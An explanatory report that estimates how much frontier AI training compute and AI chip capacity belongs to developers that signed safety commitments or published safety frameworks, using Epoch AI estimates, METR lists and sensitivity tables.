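# Share of frontier AI training compute held by developers with safety commitments

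## What is being measured: training compute and safety commitments

The share of frontier AI training compute held by developers with safety commitments measures how far voluntary promises about artificial intelligence reach. It is the fraction of the computing power behind the world's largest AI training runs that belongs to companies that have signed a public safety commitment or published a document on how they will test their models for severe risks. Developers build a model through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process very large amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The industry uses "frontier" for the most capable models of the day, which have generally also taken the most computation to train.

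The fraction matters to policymakers because governments have left so much to the companies. From 2023 onwards, governments mostly used voluntary commitments, in which officials invite developers to sign a list of promises and the developers write their own rules for keeping them. If one company signs, tests each new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and holds the model back if its safeguards fail, a competitor that signed nothing can still release an equally capable model. Self-governance can therefore work only to the extent that it covers the developers able to train the largest models. Weighting each signatory by its computing power measures that coverage better than counting signatories does.

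According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as a model neared a danger threshold, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. If a company will pause only when its rivals do, the compute held by developers outside an agreement also affects how much the agreement restrains those who signed it.

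Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same compute, and a company can train a model cheaply on the outputs of an expensive one, so a risky model may come from a fairly small run. Compute is still useful because outsiders can estimate it from chip orders, electricity supply and the length of a run, whereas they seldom see a company's algorithms or data. No organisation seems to publish the share of frontier training compute held by developers with safety commitments. Anyone who wants it must calculate it from lists of known training runs or from estimates of who owns or uses the chips and data centres.

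### FLOP, the two thresholds and the H100-equivalent

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Analysts estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the duration of the run, and the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice. That fraction is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

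Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common training format that stores each number in 16 binary digits. At a third of that peak, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days. At two to three dollars per chip-hour, renting them for that long would cost about $17 million to $25 million.

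The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s 35 days or 10,000 H100s most of a year. In calculating the share, a training run counts as frontier if it is estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, unless a higher threshold is stated.

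The measured share can depend on the compute threshold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP was near the top of the field in 2023, but by the rental arithmetic above, a well-funded start-up could afford one. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP includes many smaller developers, while a threshold of 10^26 leaves fewer, richer ones. The same signatories may account for quite different shares of the compute in each group.

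FLOP measure work done. To compare the capacity of companies that own different chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Nvidia's older A100 performs about 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, so one A100 counts as about 0.315 H100e, and a company with 100,000 A100s has about 31,500 H100e. The conversion ignores memory, networking and software, all of which affect how much of the peak a real training run achieves. It also doesn't show how the chips are used. A company with a million H100e may use most of them to answer customers' questions and only the rest for experiments and training, which together are called R&D compute.

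### Four sets of promises

The oldest of the agreements dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in 2024. The companies' promises included testing models for security risks before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, sharing information about risks and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. They did not promise to put in writing the level of danger at which they would stop. The membership also fits poorly with a measure based on training compute, because several of the sixteen companies mostly build products on other companies' models, and xAI, which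 Elon Musk launched in July 2023, is not among them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, asked for more. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, with 16 signatories from North America, Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted Zhipu, a Chinese developer that now trades as Z.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia, Magic (an American coding start-up) and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also signed in February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris (MLex, 2025).

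The central promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" in time for the Paris summit. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is fairly specific about what such a document should contain. A company should:

- assess risks before it deploys a model and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, with examples, and explain how it chose them;
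- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights;
- lay out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy the model.

Signatories also agreed to assign staff and resources to this work, and to explain what role, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking it. In a separate paragraph, they reaffirmed older practices such as red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to find its weaknesses) and labelling AI-generated content. That paragraph overlaps heavily with the White House list of 2023.

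The text gives companies considerable discretion. Each company picks its own thresholds. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has little to report. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details when disclosure would do disproportionate harm. The text does not provide for inspections or penalties. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's announcement but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

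The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary in a narrower sense, because the law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. Independent experts drafted the Code, published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), to help providers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

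Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number whose models carry systemic risk as the Act defines it. These providers must write a "safety and security framework", which *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, treats as another name for the frameworks that companies already publish. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It goes first to the EU's AI Office, and a company can meet this duty without putting the full document on its website.

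In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Eight of them had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller European firms. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had taken no public position by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. (Chinese companies have industry pledges of their own, separate from all four agreements described here.)

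The most recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The outside audit goes beyond the Seoul text, under which companies were only to consider the findings of third-party evaluators "as appropriate".

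Like the Seoul commitments, the Accord is weak on enforcement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord also hardly affects coverage, since all six companies had already signed at Seoul and published frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon, which had done the same, are not among the six.

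### Which signatories have published a framework

Several signatories missed the Seoul deadline of February 2025. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve published frameworks, all from Seoul signatories. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published less than the commitments call for.

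The Future of Life Institute later checked seven of the twenty signatories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and its findings agree with METR's on all seven. The table combines these sources with the Commission's list for the EU Code. Where the evidence dates from December 2025, a company may have published something since.

| Signatory | Base | Published safety framework | Evidence as of | EU Code (September 2026) |
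|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | China | None | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Amazon | US | Frontier Model Safety Framework | December 2025 | Signed |
| Anthropic | US | Responsible Scaling Policy | June 2026 | Signed |
| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | December 2025 | Signed |
| G42 | UAE | Frontier AI Safety Framework | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Google | US | Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | June 2026 | Signed |
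| IBM | US | Only a summary of existing governance practices | December 2025 | Signed |
| Inflection AI | US | None | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Magic | US | AGI Readiness Policy | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Meta | US | Frontier AI Framework, later the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | June 2026 | Declined |
| Microsoft | US | Frontier Governance Framework | December 2025 | Signed |
| MiniMax | China | None | December 2025 | Not listed |
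| Mistral AI | France | None | June 2026 | Signed |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Nvidia | US | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | December 2025 | Not listed |
| OpenAI | US | Preparedness Framework | June 2026 | Signed |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Only a framework for on-device AI | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None | December 2025 | Not listed |
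| xAI | US | Risk Management Framework | June 2026 | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | None | June 2026 | Not listed |

The sources for Zhipu's row disagree. In a 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute recorded Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The July 2026 edition lists the company as having no published framework, as does METR's list. These two entries are the better guide because they are more recent and agree with each other.

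Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, including its safety chapter, but as of June 2026 it had not published a safety framework.

### The signed share and the published share

Two shares can be calculated from the table. The signed share is the training compute of developers that signed the Seoul Commitments, divided by the training compute of all developers in the comparison. The published share is the training compute of developers that have published a safety framework, divided by the same total. IBM and Samsung signed but have not published a framework, so they count only towards the signed share.

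In a hypothetical case, four developers account for all frontier training, with 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of compute. The two largest have signed and published, the third has signed but not published, and the smallest has done neither. The signed share is (50 + 30 + 15) ÷ 100, or 95%, and the published share is (50 + 30) ÷ 100, or 80%. Counting companies instead of compute would give 75% and 50%.

The Seoul agreement is the best of the four for this purpose. It has signatories from the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf, and their main promise is to publish a framework, which anyone can check exists. Every developer on METR's list of published frameworks has also signed, so the share of compute held by publishers cannot exceed the share held by signatories. That could change, since developers that never signed can still publish a framework, and laws in California and the EU now require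 some developers to write one.

Both shares measure whether a company has made a safety commitment, but not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It also found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

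METR's comparison of the twelve documents shows more basic gaps. The documents from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia contain no capability thresholds, which METR describes as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The documents from Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver set no conditions for halting development, although all four companies signed a text that commits them to do so in the extreme case. Amazon and xAI still count in full towards the published share.

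The grades in the July 2026 index suggest that two companies can differ little even when only one has published a safety framework. The panel gave xAI, which has a framework, a D for safety frameworks, and Zhipu, which has none, a D-minus. A company also doesn't drop out of either share when it rewrites its framework to promise less. METR's index lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and the Future of Life Institute is still asking the company to reverse what the institute calls the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0.

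## The largest known training runs, sorted by developer

Developers that signed the Seoul Commitments account for about 96% of the compute in the largest training runs known up to mid-2025, and developers that have published a safety framework account for about 88%. Both figures are based on 33 models that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI does not group the models by their developers' safety commitments, so the shares here were calculated by matching its estimates to the signatories and frameworks described above.

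The 96% is a fairly solid description of the list. The 88% is less robust, because the published share falls to about 49% if xAI's framework doesn't count.

### How the list came together

Developers seldom announce how much compute a model took to train, so Epoch AI finds candidate models first and then estimates their compute. It searched recent releases from leading laboratories, top-ranked models on standard tests, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough chips for a very large run: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It reviewed other developers more briefly.

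To find models from lesser-known developers, the institute looked for any test score at least as high as the lowest score among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, three early models above the threshold. It used a lower bar on two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, and checked every model that outscored those just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B. Video generators have no standard tests, so it compared their output quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly below the threshold. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model above the threshold.

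This procedure covers committed developers more closely than uncommitted ones. Of the seven companies that got the exhaustive review, all but ByteDance have signed at Seoul and published a framework. A model that the search missed is therefore more likely to come from a developer without commitments, which would make both shares a little too high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly cautions that the institute's wider dataset of notable models is manually curated and not a census.

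The list also covers only publicly disclosed models, so it omits large models that companies keep for internal use. It counts a base model and later versions built on it as one entry, as with the many variants of Llama 3.1-405B.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

Developers occasionally report a model's training compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2. For other models, Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, describes three methods of estimating it.

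The institute prefers to count the operations. A model processes its training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forwards to get an output, which takes about one multiplication and one addition for every weight, or 2 FLOP per weight. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust the weights, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token:

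training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens × passes over the data

Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this formula corresponds to a single pass over about 15.6 trillion tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula includes only the weights in use.

When the size of the model or its dataset is secret, analysts can fall back on the chip-based calculation described earlier. OpenAI said that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach), that comes to:

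2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Estimating compute from the number of chips and the length of the run also requires a figure for utilisation. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, and guessing it introduces an error that counting operations avoids. The estimates for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok models use this hardware-based method, and for GPT-4 the number of chips and the length of the run also come from second-hand reports.

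The third method infers compute from test scores. Epoch AI plots scores on a test against training compute for models whose compute it knows, fits an S-shaped curve, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. It repeats this for several tests and takes the median. Newer models perform better with the same training compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute on each answer and may therefore score higher than their training alone would suggest.

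To test this method, the institute removed models with known compute from the data and then estimated their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the true figure of 3.0 × 10^24, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

Five of the seven test estimates were too high, and two of them put models above the threshold when they were actually below it. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25 when the institute removed the whole Llama 3 family. Some models listed because of their test scores may therefore belong just below the threshold. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 1.6 × 10^25, are the closest to it.

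The institute labels nine of its 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Of the speculative entries, only Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 have a figure.

### The sum by developer

The table gives each estimate in units of 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 appears as 2.1. The 25 models with an estimate total 124.2 units, or about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Developer | Estimates (10^25 FLOP) | Total | Share of all compute | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework |
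|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2 3.0; Grok-3 46.0 | 49.0 | 39.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 1.6; 3.5 Sonnet 3.6; 3.7 Sonnet 3.4; Sonnet 4 5.0; Opus 4 15.0 | 28.6 | 23.0% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 2.1; GPT-4 Turbo 2.2; GPT-4o 3.8; GPT-4.5 6.4 (no figure: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora) | 14.5 | 11.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B 3.8; Llama 4 Behemoth 5.2 | 9.0 | 7.2% | Yes | Yes |
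| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5.0; Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.6 (no figure: Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3) | 6.6 | 5.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 1.2; GLM-4-Plus 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.9% | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 1.1; Mistral Large 2 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.6% | Yes | No |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0% | No | No |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 1.0; Inflection-2.5 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6% | Yes | No |
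| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Aramco | Metabrain 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9% | No | No |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9% | No | No |

Of the developers on the list, only ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco did not sign at Seoul. Together they have 2.5 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 4.7 units. The signatories' share is (124.2 − 4.7) ÷ 124.2, or 96.2%.

Zhipu, Mistral and Inflection signed, but METR lists them as having published no framework. Together they have 4.8 + 3.2 + 2.0 = 10.0 units. Subtracting these as well leaves 109.5, so the published share is 109.5 ÷ 124.2, or 88.2%.

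The shares are lower when counted by model instead of compute, because developers without commitments have smaller training runs. Signatories made 30 of the 33 models (91%), and developers with frameworks made 24 (73%). The nine models from developers without a framework average 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Among models from developers with a framework, the 16 that have compute figures average 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run by a non-signatory is ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

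At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, both shares are 100%, but that is because just two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above it.

The individual rows are less reliable than the totals. Google has only 5.3% because four of its six models have no figure, so its share doesn't show that it trains less than Meta. The table also applies each developer's most recent known status to every model it ever trained. GPT-4 therefore counts as a committed developer's model, although OpenAI trained it before anyone had drafted the Seoul text.

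### How much depends on xAI

Grok-3 accounts for 46.0 of the 124.2 units of compute in the sum, or 37%. Claude Opus 4, the next largest run, used about a third as much. Without Grok-3, the signed share would be 94% and the published share 81%, so the high figures do not depend on that run as long as xAI counts as committed.

There is reason to doubt that xAI should count as committed, because METR found that its framework sets no conditions for halting development. If xAI is counted as uncommitted, the published share is (109.5 − 49.0) ÷ 124.2, or 49%. If a framework must contain both capability thresholds and halting conditions, Nvidia is also excluded and the share is 47%.

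The six developers that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 are the same six on this list with published frameworks, so the Accord also covers 88%. The EU Code's coverage again depends on xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Code covers 82% if that signature counts and 43% if only full signatories count.

The share of compute depends more on how xAI is treated than on which agreement is chosen. It is 88% counting developers with a public promise that outsiders can look up, and just under half counting only compute covered by a promise to stop in some circumstances.

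### Which errors could change the answer

An error that scales every estimate by the same factor cancels out of the shares. The shares change only if the errors differ between committed and uncommitted developers, or if the list is missing models. The table gives the shares under several unfavourable or extreme assumptions. The last column treats xAI as uncommitted.

| Change to the sum | Signed share | Published share | Published share without xAI |
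|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| Eight models with no figure added at 10^25 FLOP each | 96% | 89% | 52% |
| The same eight added at 5 × 10^25 each | 97% | 91% | 61% |
| Grok-3 three times smaller | 95% | 84% | 65% |
| Grok-3 three times larger | 98% | 93% | 28% |
| Test-based estimates for developers with frameworks deleted | 96% | 86% | 39% |
| All estimates for developers without frameworks multiplied by five | 87% | 60% | 33% |
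| 22 borderline models added at 10^25 each, all from uncommitted developers | 82% | 75% | 41% |

The eight models without a figure cannot lower either share, because OpenAI made four and Google made four, and both companies have signed and published. Epoch AI includes the five language models because they perform at least as well as models above the threshold, or probably build on a model that does. It includes the three video generators (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) because they outperform Movie Gen, which fell just short of the threshold. For all eight, it also considers how many chips the developer had. Some of their compute may already be in the sum, since Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

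Errors in the test-based estimates have little effect on the published share. Seven figures rest mainly on test scores, and six of those belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those six total 19.2 units, and removing them would lower the published share by only about two points. The seventh is Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 units. If its true compute were five times higher, at the upper end of the method's 90% interval, the published share would be 79%.

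The multiply-by-five row assumes that all nine estimates for Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Aramco and Huawei are too low by a factor of five. This is a much harsher test than the evidence calls for. Four of the nine carry the high-precision label. For three of those, the developers disclosed enough to count the operations, and Inflection announced the compute for the fourth, Inflection-2. Even under this test, the published share stays at 60%.

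Including Inflection-2.5 is a judgement call that changes the published share by less than one percentage point. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and off the list. The institute raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much.

Missing models are a bigger worry. Epoch AI identified 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. They include the video generators Kling, from Kuaishou, and Seedance, from ByteDance, two Chinese companies that are not Seoul signatories. The last row of the table assumes that all 22 models used exactly 10^25 FLOP and came from uncommitted developers. To bring the published share down to 50%, they would have to average about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP each, more than the estimate for GPT-4o. That is very unlikely for models that Epoch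 thinks are below the threshold.

The estimate of Grok-3's training compute is labeled high-precision, but it relies on the training time, the hardware available and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. If xAI counts as committed, an error of a factor of three in either direction would move the published share of 88% by only four or five points. If xAI counts as uncommitted, the share is 49%, and the same error could put it anywhere from 28% to 65%.

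### Runs since mid-2025

Epoch AI has not extended the list of 33 models since mid-2025, and the shares of 96% and 88% cover only those models. It still updates the underlying database, which it offers as four downloads. One covers "frontier models", meaning those in the top five by training compute when they were released. A March 2026 copy of the data on DataHub has one field for models estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP and another for models that may exceed it. Readers can update the shares by taking the models estimated to exceed the threshold, adding up their compute by organisation and marking each organisation as signed, published or neither.

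New rows depend on what developers disclose, and developers now disclose less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, frontier laboratories have stopped reporting the number of weights in their models, so analysts can't calculate training compute by counting operations. They can still estimate it in other ways, but with less information.

Public knowledge of the largest training runs seems to have fallen behind. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question opened in September 2025, cited xAI's Grok 4 as the largest model to date. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI also estimated on the same page that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, which would imply a run of about 2.5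 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Either growth has slowed sharply or developers have trained larger models without giving outsiders enough information to measure them.

Adding Grok 4 to the sum raises the published share to 92%, or cuts it to 35% if xAI counts as uncommitted. These figures may count some compute twice, because the institute's totals include the compute of any earlier model that a developer used as a base. If xAI built Grok 4 from Grok-3, the estimate for Grok 4 already includes Grok-3's compute. Replacing Grok-3 with Grok 4 avoids this and gives 89% and 47%, almost the same as before Grok 4 was added.

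The published estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI scaled up from Grok-3 to estimate that the run took 246 million H100-hours, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At the usual 30% to 50% utilisation, that many hours would produce between 2.7 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the published figure.

Later runs by committed developers can only raise the shares. With xAI still counted as committed, developers without frameworks would need to add about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's training compute, to bring the published share down to half, even if everyone else added nothing.

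Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Training compute here covers only the final run that produces a model, not the earlier experiments. At the rental prices used earlier, GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $110 million to $160 million, or 2% to 3% of the 2024 figure. Most of what a laboratory spends on research compute is missing from a list of final runs, so measuring it requires looking at the chips.

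## Who owns the chips and the largest data centres

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which have all published safety frameworks, owned roughly two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. xAI owned about another 3%. These shares come from matching the list of published frameworks to Epoch AI's estimates of who has bought the world's AI chips.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's data on individual data centres help because they include the main users of most large sites. In June 2026, sites used by developers with safety frameworks accounted for about 88% of the capacity in those data.

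### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered since 2022, mainly using the revenue that vendors report and estimates of average chip prices. It then assigns the chips to owners and converts the counts into H100 equivalents (H100e).

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Through 2025 it kept them all, renting some to cloud customers, so the institute counts every TPU as Google's. The institute counts Trainium and Inferentia chips as Amazon's and assigns Huawei's Ascend chips to a single group of Chinese customers. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves because those companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

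Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners because the company supplies most of the world's AI compute to many customers, often through server manufacturers. For most of 2025, Nvidia reported that "large cloud service providers" made up about 50% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that its top five customers, a group that also includes Meta, made up slightly over 50%.

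Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for 5.6%. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% equals a little over 21% of data-centre revenue. The research firm Omdia independently estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta.

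Epoch AI then checks these shares against the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. Meta's capital spending grew rapidly in 2025. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, as it did in 2024, a smaller share of its capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, which seems unlikely during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

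The largest buyers also pay about 5% to 10% less per chip than smaller cloud companies, so their money buys slightly more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If they pay a discount *d* and make up a share *h* of the market, the correction is:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, this raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

Epoch AI estimates the holdings of two other owners from data-centre capacity instead of sales. For xAI, it uses its own estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the company's two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts (MW) of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 MW a year later. Using the power each type of chip needs, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including some chips still waiting for electricity.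 As a check, it calculated that the running chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

Finally, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with different plausible values for uncertain inputs such as Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales. The median result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

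Many of these uncertainties don't affect the share held by companies with safety commitments. If Microsoft owns fewer Nvidia chips than estimated and Amazon owns more, the share stays the same because both have published a framework. The share depends on how the chips are split between companies with frameworks and everyone else, and Nvidia's statements about its largest customers limit the possible error in that split. Oracle is the main exception. Only Omdia had estimated its Nvidia purchases, and only for 2024, so Epoch AI inferred the 2025 figure largely from capital spending.

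### The owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that total at about 20 million H100e and Meta's holding at 2.3 million.

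Oracle did not sign at Seoul and is not on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, so its chips must be subtracted from the 71%. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, or 7% to 8% of Nvidia's sales. At the same pace, it would have bought nearly 700,000 over the full year. In 2024, Nvidia sold about a third as much compute and Oracle bought about 5% of it, which adds roughly 150,000. Faster sales in late 2025, earlier purchases and some AMD chips probably bring Oracle's holdings to about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the total.

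That leaves the other four hyperscalers with about 66%, or 13.2 million H100e. The table shows the full calculation. Microsoft and Amazon share a row because their combined figure comes from subtracting the shares of Google, Meta and Oracle from the 71%.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of total | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | Yes |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 5.9 million | 30% | Yes |
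| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% | Yes |
| Oracle | About 1.0 million | 5% | No |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | No |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | Yes |
| Chinese companies | About 1.0 million | 5% | No |
| All others | About 3.4 million | 17% | Mostly unknown |

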